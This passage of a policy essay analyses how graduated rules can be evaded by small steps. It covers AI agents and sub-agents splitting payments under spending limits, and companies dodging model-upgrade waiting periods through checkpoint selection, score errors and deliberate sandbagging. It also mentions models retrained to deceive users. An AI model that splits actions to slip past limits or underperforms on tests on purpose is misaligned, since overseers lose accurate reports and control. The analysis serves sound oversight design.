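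US cash law has a simpler graduated duty. Under the U.S. Code, a bank must verify the identity of anyone who buys cashier's checks with $3,000 or more in cash, well below the amount that triggers a report. Congress added this rule in November 1988, three weeks after Ratzlaf's trip. The rule doesn't stop anyone from buying a check for $9,500, but it gives investigators a record of who did.

The table compares these rules for an agent that sends $1,000,000 in eleven parts. Only the last column includes the firm's other payments. It shows the effect on a firm that pays each of ten established suppliers $2,000 every working day.

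| Rule | One receiving account | Eleven new receiving accounts | Effect on the ordinary firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold on single payments from $100,000 | Minutes | Minutes | No holds |
| Seven-day total for the whole firm | 70 days | 70 days | One review every five working days, with a restart |
| Seven-day total for each recipient | 70 days | Minutes | No holds |
| The same, with new recipients counted as one | 70 days | 70 days | No holds |
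| Random review of one dollar in 100,000 | 1 in 22,000 chance of no review | 1 in 22,000 chance of no review | One review every five working days on average |
| One day's delay per $100,000 of running total | Last part leaves after 10 days | Last part leaves after 10 days | Payments wait up to a day |

A sensible firm would probably combine several of these rules. Adding up transactions by recipient, with all new recipients counted as a single recipient, interferes least with ordinary business. Random review gives some protection against a thief willing to wait out any counting period.

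### Many agents for one principal

All these totals fail if the software can't identify whose payments to add up. One principal, the person or firm an agent acts for, can have many agents. Setting up a new company to hold another bank account takes paperwork and usually days, but starting another copy of an AI agent takes seconds. If each copy has its own seven-day limit of $100,000, eleven of them can send the million dollars at once.

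Agents can also create sub-agents and give them part of a task. If the manufacturer's agent can start three sub-agents and each of those can start three more, there can be thirteen agents. If each has its own limit, together they could send almost $1.3 million without a hold, even though allowing only three sub-agents per agent sounds cautious.

*Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) proposes setting limits for a whole application, meaning all the agents, tools and data sources working together on a task. Its sample specification lets a coordinating agent start up to three sub-agents, with at most two levels of delegation. The whole application can spend at most one dollar and run for at most three minutes. A manufacturer could limit payments in the same way, so that a new sub-agent draws on the existing allowance instead of getting its own.

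In this design, every tool call relevant to these limits passes through a common layer of software, which can allow the call, block it, alter it or send it to a person. The layer decides based on the request and a few records, such as the remaining budget. A separate program, the orchestrator, tracks all the agents' actions over longer periods and can change their permissions. Since the orchestrator may be an AI model, a fixed program checks its changes against the specification. Raising a limit requires approval from outside the application.

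A shared total can still fail if several agents make requests at the same moment. Suppose eleven agents each ask to send $90,909, and the software checks all eleven requests before recording any payment. The running total is zero at each check, so every payment goes out. To prevent this, the software has to reserve each request's amount before it checks the next request.

Luo and Leon-Garcia ran a prototype 50 times on each of three sample applications. A script stood in for the human reviewer and approved every request. The test shows that software can interrupt agents at set points and enforce limits while they work. It does not show how well a person would recognise a split payment, or how the system would perform against an agent trained to get around the limits.

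The design also covers only one application at a time. The manufacturer might use one company's agent to buy steel and another's to manage its cash, each built on a third company's model. Each provider would see only its own agent's payments, just as each of Ratzlaf's banks saw only its own check. Gardhouse and colleagues call the wider difficulty the "many-hands problem". They argue that the EU's AI Act relies on providers to disclose information to one another, and that this does not adequately address responsibility spread among several companies.

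The total therefore has to be kept somewhere every payment passes through. For a firm with one bank, that could be the bank. A firm with several banks would need its own payment system.

To add up payments by principal, the system needs a way to link each agent to its principal. Every request could carry the principal's identifier, and the system could refuse any request without one. A bank that has already checked a customer's identity could issue the first credential. An agent with $90,000 left in its weekly allowance could then give each of three sub-agents a credential for $30,000, leaving nothing for it to spend itself.

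Under FinCEN's presumption, banks treat separately incorporated companies as independent because many of them are. The system should presume the opposite about AI agents with the same principal, because they usually serve the same interests and creating a second agent is too easy to count as evidence of independence. It should add up their payments unless the principal shows that they work separately. For example, a retailer could give each of its forty branches its own limit if a different manager reviews the holds at each branch.

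If every merchant could see a common identifier, merchants could combine their records and trace everything a person's agents had bought. To protect privacy, the bank could see who the person is while each merchant receives a number that works for a single purchase.

Identifiers don't help when several principals work together or when someone steals their credentials. Eleven people could each tell their own agent to send $90,909 to the same account. Every identifier would be genuine and every payment within its limit. The receiving bank could still add up the payments and hold the money before the recipient can withdraw it.

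## Rules that count small model upgrades together

Model upgrades are harder to add up than payments because they have no agreed unit, and it is often unclear where one upgrade ends and the next begins. Laws in the EU and California add up the computing power used in training. Anthropic's earlier safety policy combined computing power with elapsed time. annawang would compare each model's capability with that of the last model to complete its wait.

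### What counts as a new model

Product names don't reliably show when a model has changed. AI Central's *Nothing Lasts Forever*, a newsletter post from August 2026, explains that each of Anthropic's names for specific model versions refers to one frozen set of weights. OpenAI's Sol, Terra and Luna names refer to levels of capability, and the company can change the checkpoint behind them. A rule that counted upgrades by name would miss those changes. Counting every change to the weights would include too many, because each step of training alters them.

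An AI system can also become more capable while the model's weights stay the same. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) counts a model's prompts and the databases it can search as parts of an AI system, because they strongly influence what the system can do. Tools, a memory of earlier work and more computing time have similar effects. For example, a model allowed an hour per problem often solves more problems than one allowed a minute.

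| Change | Do the weights change? | Does training compute rise? | Does a capability test detect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A later checkpoint | Yes | Yes | Usually |
| Further training on particular tasks | Yes | Yes, often only a little | If the test covers those tasks |
| New tools or databases | No | No | Only if testers include them |
| A growing memory | No | No | Only if the tested copy has the memory |
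| More computing time per answer | No | No | Only if testers allow the same time |
| Many copies working together | No | No | Only if testers run them together |

### Adding up training compute

Nannini and colleagues explain that the EU's AI Act places extra duties on the provider of a general-purpose model if training took more than 10^25 FLOPs or if the European Commission designates the model. The Act counts cumulative training compute, so a company can't stay below the threshold by training in stages. If it uses 6 × 10^24 FLOPs in the first stage and 5 × 10^24 in the second, the total is 1.1 × 10^25 and the duties apply.

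This works for deciding which models need closer supervision, but a waiting period needs a trigger that can apply repeatedly, and a model crosses the threshold only once. Today's leading models are already about a hundred times above it, so no later upgrade to them would cross it again.

Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that trained the original. This threshold is an indicative test of who is responsible for the model, and it does not impose a waiting period.

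The guidelines leave it unclear whether successive modifications count together. If training the original model took 3 × 10^25 FLOPs, the limit for a modification is 10^25. A company could train it further in three rounds of 9 × 10^24 FLOPs each. No round would exceed the limit, but together they would use 90% as much computing power as the original training. If the rounds count together, the company would pass the limit during the second round.

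The result also depends on what "the original" means. If each round is compared with all the training before it, the limit grows every time. Five rounds of just under a third each would then multiply the total by almost (4/3)^5, or about 4.2, without any round reaching the one-third limit. A drafter could prevent this by adding up all later training, including training by other companies, and comparing it with the original model's training alone. If other companies' training didn't count, one company could add 30% and sell the result to a second company, which could add another 30%.

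The one-third test also doesn't cover a company's upgrades to its own model. The Commission generally treats further training by the provider as part of the same model's lifecycle, however much the provider adds. A waiting-period rule would have to cover these upgrades, because they are what it is meant to slow down.

California's SB 53 deals with successive modifications more clearly. Its threshold of 10^26 FLOPs counts the computation used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. (Fine-tuning is further training on a narrower set of examples, and reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding good results.) A developer that uses 9 × 10^25 FLOPs for the original run and then modifies the model twice, using 6 × 10^24 FLOPs each time, crosses the threshold with the second modification.

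This total has the same limitation as the EU's because a model crosses it only once. SB 53 also requires a new public report when a developer deploys a "substantially modified" version of a frontier model, and that duty can recur. But the law sets no numerical threshold for "substantially" and doesn't specify whether to compare the new version with the previous one or with the last one that had a report.

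The reporting duty does not cover internal use either, because in SB 53 "deploy" means making a model available to a third party. Other laws may be broader. Before SB 53 passed, Stix and colleagues reviewed more than 20 enacted and proposed legal texts on AI in the United States and the EU. They concluded that most could be read to cover more than public or commercial release, and that some explicitly included internal use.

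### Anthropic's earlier policy

Training compute is an imperfect measure of capability because methods improve. If researchers find a way to train an equally good model with half the computing power, the old amount produces a better model. Effective compute corrects for this by multiplying the actual amount by the gain in efficiency. A model trained with twice the computing power of an earlier one, using methods twice as efficient, has four times the effective compute.

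Anthropic's safety policy of October 2024 required the company to reassess a model's dangerous abilities if effective compute had risen fourfold, or if six months of improvements from fine-tuning and similar methods had accumulated. The company measured the rise in compute from the last fully assessed model, so small steps counted together. For example, three upgrades that each multiplied effective compute by 1.6 would together multiply it by about 4.1 and require an assessment.

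The six-month condition covered improvements that nobody knew how to measure in compute, such as better prompts and tools. Time is a crude substitute for capability, but a company cannot avoid the six-month condition by splitting an upgrade into smaller ones. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists timelines for repeated evaluation among the elements these policies share, with tests during training, before deployment and after deployment.

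Anthropic released seven Opus models between May 2025 and July 2026, by AI Central's count, or about one every two and a half months. Under the six-month condition alone, the company could have released two of them between assessments. Anthropic also made its own estimates of effective compute, so outsiders could not easily have checked whether a rise was 3.8-fold or 4.2-fold.

In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with one built around safety roadmaps and periodic risk reports. A periodic report can cover everything that has changed since the previous one, even if the company made the changes in many small steps. But if the report appears after researchers have begun using a model, nobody has a chance to examine the model first, so a waiting period cannot rely on periodic reports alone.

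### Measuring from the last cleared model

annawang proposes a last-cleared baseline. A family of models is covered as soon as any of its checkpoints, from early or late in training, is "substantially more capable" than the last model to complete its wait. Models below a minimum capability are exempt, so a small company that doubles the ability of a harmless chatbot doesn't have to wait.

Neither the proposal nor Amodei's plan for a wait of 60 to 90 days puts a number on "substantially" or "significantly". A real series of models can show how much the result depends on the starting point used to measure a rise in capability. Epoch AI's capability index for 2026 includes nine record-setting OpenAI models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 Pro. In the table, a wait applies to any rise of at least 5 points, an illustrative threshold, and GPT-5 counts as already cleared.

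| Model | Score | Rise over the previous model | Rise over the last cleared model | Wait under the last-cleared baseline? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 150.0 | – | – | Starting point |
| Second | 150.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | No |
| Third | 153.8 | 3.3 | 3.8 | No |
| Fourth | 154.7 | 0.9 | 4.7 | No |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 155.9 | 1.2 | 5.9 | Yes |
| Sixth | 156.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | No |
| Seventh | 157.9 | 1.7 | 2.0 | No |
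| Eighth | 158.6 | 0.7 | 2.7 | No |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.3 | 2.7 | 5.4 | Yes |

The largest single rise is 3.3 points, so a rule that compared each model with the previous one would never require a wait, even though the total rise is 11.3 points. A rule that compared each model with the last cleared one would require a wait twice, at 155.9 and 161.3. The first rule would fail even without any attempt at evasion by OpenAI, because the steps between ordinary product releases were small enough to stay under the limit.

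With a last-cleared baseline, a model in use without a wait is always less than 5 points above one that completed a wait. With the other rule, eight upgrades of 4.9 points each would add 39.2 points without a wait. Changing the size of the trigger gives these results for the same nine models:

| Trigger | Waits, measured from the previous model | Waits, measured from the last cleared model | Largest rise in use without a wait, under the last-cleared baseline |
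|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 4 | 4 | 0.9 points |
| 2.5 points | 2 | 3 | 2.4 points |
| 5 points | 0 | 2 | 4.7 points |
| 10 points | 0 | 1 | 8.6 points |

Even when a rule compares each new model with the last one cleared, some capability gains go unreviewed, so reviewers need a safety margin. If they believe that models become dangerous at 165 points and a 5-point gain triggers a review, clearing a model at 161.3 would let a successor reach 166.2 without review. They should apply stricter tests to any model above 160, or lower the trigger as models approach the dangerous level.

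The tables assume that each wait ends before the next model arrives. If the sixth model, at 156.2, had appeared while GPT-5.3 Codex was still waiting, the last cleared model would have been GPT-5, and the sixth would have had to wait too. This is sensible because otherwise a company could train a model slightly past the one under review and start using it immediately.

Anthropic's own trigger has the opposite weakness. Its 14-day wait applies to each model that "advances the frontier", as Channel NewsAsia reported on 30 November 2026. Read literally, that phrase sets no minimum size, so a rise of 0.3 points over the best existing model would trigger the wait. Anthropic could read the phrase more loosely to avoid waiting for every minor improvement, but then it too would need a baseline and a minimum improvement over it.

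### Which model to use as the baseline

Annawang refers to the last model to complete its wait but does not specify which company's. If any company's model counts, a company at 150 points could jump to 160 without waiting because a rival's model had already completed its wait at 160. This might be acceptable if the rule's only purpose were to slow the frontier. But a wait meant for review needs a separate baseline for each company, because a hidden fault belongs to a particular model and a rival's tests provide no information about it.

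The baseline should also be the strongest model the company has cleared, which may not be the latest. A company might clear a frontier model at 156 and then a cheaper, faster one at 145. If the cheaper model were the baseline, a minor update to the frontier model would look like a rise of more than 11 points.

Reviewers also need to know which weights they have cleared. In April 2025, The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reported that safety testers were examining intermediate checkpoints of models that OpenAI was still developing. A former technical employee called this bad practice, while OpenAI said the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. A last-cleared baseline can work whether or not the checkpoints closely match the final models. If testers cleared a checkpoint that scored 155.9 and the finished model scored 156.5, the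 baseline would stay at 155.9, and the 0.6-point gain would count towards the next wait.

Once a family is covered, annawang's rule makes all its checkpoints wait, including those below the trigger. Read literally, this includes checkpoints already in use. Suppose a company's last cleared model scored 150. A checkpoint from a new family scores 154, and researchers start using it at once because the family isn't covered. Three weeks later, another checkpoint scores 155.5, and the family becomes covered. The researchers would then have to stop using the first checkpoint too, unless the company had filed its hash early enough for the wait to be over. A company that expects to reach the trigger therefore has a reason to file hashes from the beginning.

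A company can't evade the rule by giving a model a new family name, because each new model is compared with the last cleared one, whatever its name. Dividing abilities among several models might get around the rule, though. One model could get better at writing code and another at planning experiments, each gaining 4 points, and together they could do research that neither could do alone. The equivalent of adding up payments from several accounts would be to test the models together whenever researchers use them together.

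### Errors and cheating in the scores

Test scores are estimates, so a small error can decide whether an upgrade crosses a threshold. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 5.4 points higher than GPT-5.3 Codex. If Epoch had scored the earlier model half a point higher, the difference would have been 4.9 points and the trigger would not have fired.

Suppose each score has a standard error of 1 point and the errors are independent. The difference between two scores has a standard error of about 1.4 points. A model that had really improved by 6 points would avoid the 5-point trigger about 24% of the time, and one that had improved by 4 points would have to wait equally often. A company could make a wait less likely by testing the new model five times and reporting the lowest score, which would be about 1.2 points too low on average. A real rise of 5.9 points would then typically be reported as about 4.7.

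A last-cleared baseline corrects many of these errors later. If GPT-5.3 Codex had scored 154.9 by mistake, it would not have triggered a wait, but the sixth model's score of 156.2 would have. A rule that compares each model only with the one before it can't correct the error this way, because the missed rise becomes part of the new baseline.

An error in the baseline lasts longer, because too high a score for the cleared model gives the company extra room for every upgrade until the next wait. Reviewers could prevent much of this by keeping a copy of the cleared model and retesting it alongside each new one on the same questions. They could also require a wait whenever the plausible range of the difference between the two models' scores includes 5 points. This would delay more harmless upgrades but give companies a reason to pay for more precise tests.

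The AI Futures Project expects that some companies could also cheat by deliberately making their AIs underperform on tests of AI research. It suggests fine-tuning a model on research tasks before testing it, since a model with a hidden ability should then improve suspiciously fast. Automated auditors could also search the company's research for signs that it trained the model to fail. The group thinks this cheating would probably be detectable, though it doesn't report having tried these methods.

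Testers have to fine-tune both the old and new models for a fair comparison. Suppose fine-tuning adds 3 points to any model's score. Testers fine-tune the old model, raising its score from 150 to 153, but have no time to fine-tune the new one, which scores 156. The rise then looks like 3 points instead of 6. The Decoder describes a related problem at OpenAI, which had promised to test specially fine-tuned models for biological misuse but reportedly did so only with older, less capable models. Its safety report on o3-mini gave a fine-tuning result for GPT-4o and none for newer models.

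Perplexity, the measure of text prediction that OpenAI favours, could supplement the index. OpenAI has released data on the perplexity of its models over time, according to thezvi. Perplexity takes little compute to calculate for every checkpoint and changes smoothly, which makes small steps easier to see. But training that makes a model more useful as an assistant can make it worse at predicting ordinary text, so perplexity might rise or fall for reasons unrelated to danger. It also doesn't reflect what a model can do with a new tool.

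### Improvements that a score can miss

An average can hide a large rise in one ability. A model that gains 4 points on the whole index but 12 on automating AI research would stay below the trigger, even though a speed limit is meant to control that kind of change. The AI Futures Project suggests a measure that concentrates on risky capabilities such as AI research and includes some private benchmarks that companies cannot train for. A rule could also set separate baselines for AI research, cybersecurity and biology, and require a wait when a model's score rises far enough above any one of them.

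AI Central notes that models with identical benchmark results may produce output different enough to break a customer's software. Their safety can presumably differ too, since a company might retrain a model in a way that adds no capability but makes it more willing to deceive its users. No capability trigger would catch that change, so a reviewer would need to test behaviour separately after each substantial round of training.

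Changes outside the weights are harder to catch because a hash of the weights doesn't reveal them. A cleared model's weights keep the same hash when researchers give it internet access, ten times as much computing time and a thousand copies to work with. A company could file its settings along with the hash, including the available tools, the time limit per task and the number of copies. If researchers wanted to exceed those settings, the company would have to test the new arrangement against the last cleared one.

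Suppose a model scores 156 with a one-hour limit, and its waiting period ends. Researchers later raise the limit to ten hours, and the score rises to 159. They then add a tool for running experiments, and the score reaches 161.5. The total rise is 5.5 points, enough to require a new wait under the 5-point rule, although the weights have not changed.

An agent's memory is harder to cover because it grows with every task. Testing the agent after each new note would be impractical, so the rule would need a schedule, perhaps monthly. This would at least catch slow growth, as Anthropic's six-month condition did. The tests would have to use copies of the agent with their accumulated memories, since a fresh copy would not show what the agent had learned.

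The EU's AI Act already distinguishes between planned and substantial changes to high-risk systems, although for a different purpose. A "substantial modification" can require a new assessment, whereas adaptation that the provider planned for does not. Nannini and colleagues find this boundary difficult to draw for agents whose behaviour drifts during use. They conclude that a high-risk agent whose drift nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements. By early 2026, the EU's AI Office had published no specific guidance on agents, autonomous tool use or changes in behaviour.

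### The incentive to test fewer checkpoints

Under annawang's coverage test, a single capable checkpoint covers a whole family, so a company has some reason not to look for one. If a 90-day training run crosses the trigger on day 50, a company that tests every ten days will find out that day. A company that tests only at the end can claim for another 40 days that the family isn't covered, and let researchers use earlier checkpoints.

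A company could avoid a wait more easily by testing very few of its checkpoints than by saving fewer, because it needs the saved copies to recover from crashes and undo failed training. The rule should therefore require tests at fixed points, for example after every 10% of the planned computing power, with an extra test when a company extends the run. If a later test shows that the family was already above the trigger, the rule could apply from the date of the checkpoint that crossed it, and the company would face annawang's penalty for wrongly claiming an exemption.

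Someone other than the company should also choose some of the checkpoints to test. In the arrangement thezvi describes, Apollo Research gets access to "selected" models and training checkpoints at OpenAI. That may be enough to study whether models could work against their developers. But if the company did the selecting, it would not be enough to enforce a coverage test, because the company could leave out the only checkpoint above the trigger. An auditor with a list of all saved checkpoints could test a few at random.

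### Rules with no allowance for small steps

Splitting a decision into small steps evades a rule only when small steps are exempt, so a rule-maker could remove the exemption. A model one point better than its predecessor would then need the same reviews as one ten points better. OpenAI partly takes this approach in its safety reviews before internal use and before release, where it examines a model's safeguards as well as the model.

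The word "model" leaves a loophole. If OpenAI treated an improved checkpoint as an update to a model already in internal use, the checkpoint would not need a new review. To close it, a law with the same structure would have to count any replacement of weights in use as a new deployment, at least until an auditor agreed that the change was trivial.

Another way to do without the exemption is to put a lag on the models used in AI research. The AI Futures Project proposed an age limit, and *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) describes a version based on capability, in which researchers may use a new model if it is no more capable than the company's models from *X* months ago. If a company's best model six months ago scored 153.8, its researchers could use a cheaper and faster model with the same score, even if it had finished training yesterday.

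This version works like a rolling window for capability. A company gains nothing by releasing ten small upgrades instead of one large one, because it has to wait for the same limit to rise before each release. But unlike an age limit, this rule needs a capability test, which can be inaccurate or open to cheating.

A company can also evade an age limit by splitting an upgrade into small steps if the rule counts from a model's original training date. It could take a nine-month-old model and train it a little more every week. After a year, the model might be close to the frontier while still counting as old. The age should therefore run from the last change to the weights, and the company's researchers could keep using an unaltered copy while the altered one waited. This rule would still not cover new tools, so a lag based on age also needs limits on tools and computing time.

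A freeze sets a fixed capability limit, and no model above it may help with AI research. There is no need to count small steps towards the limit, because the rule depends only on whether a model is above it. Choosing the limit is difficult. The AI Futures Project thinks a fixed limit would be feasible within one country only if it were fairly high, and a high limit would have no effect until models reached it.

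A rule can also limit a company's use of computing power without counting its models. In their comparison, elifland and romeo rate a cap on the percentage of computing power used for capabilities research as good as a lag or freeze, or slightly better. Political feasibility aside, they would combine the cap with a lag, because the cap slows progress immediately and the lag has more effect in the long run. The cap would also limit a company's gains from upgrades too small to trigger a wait, because the company would have less computing power to develop them.
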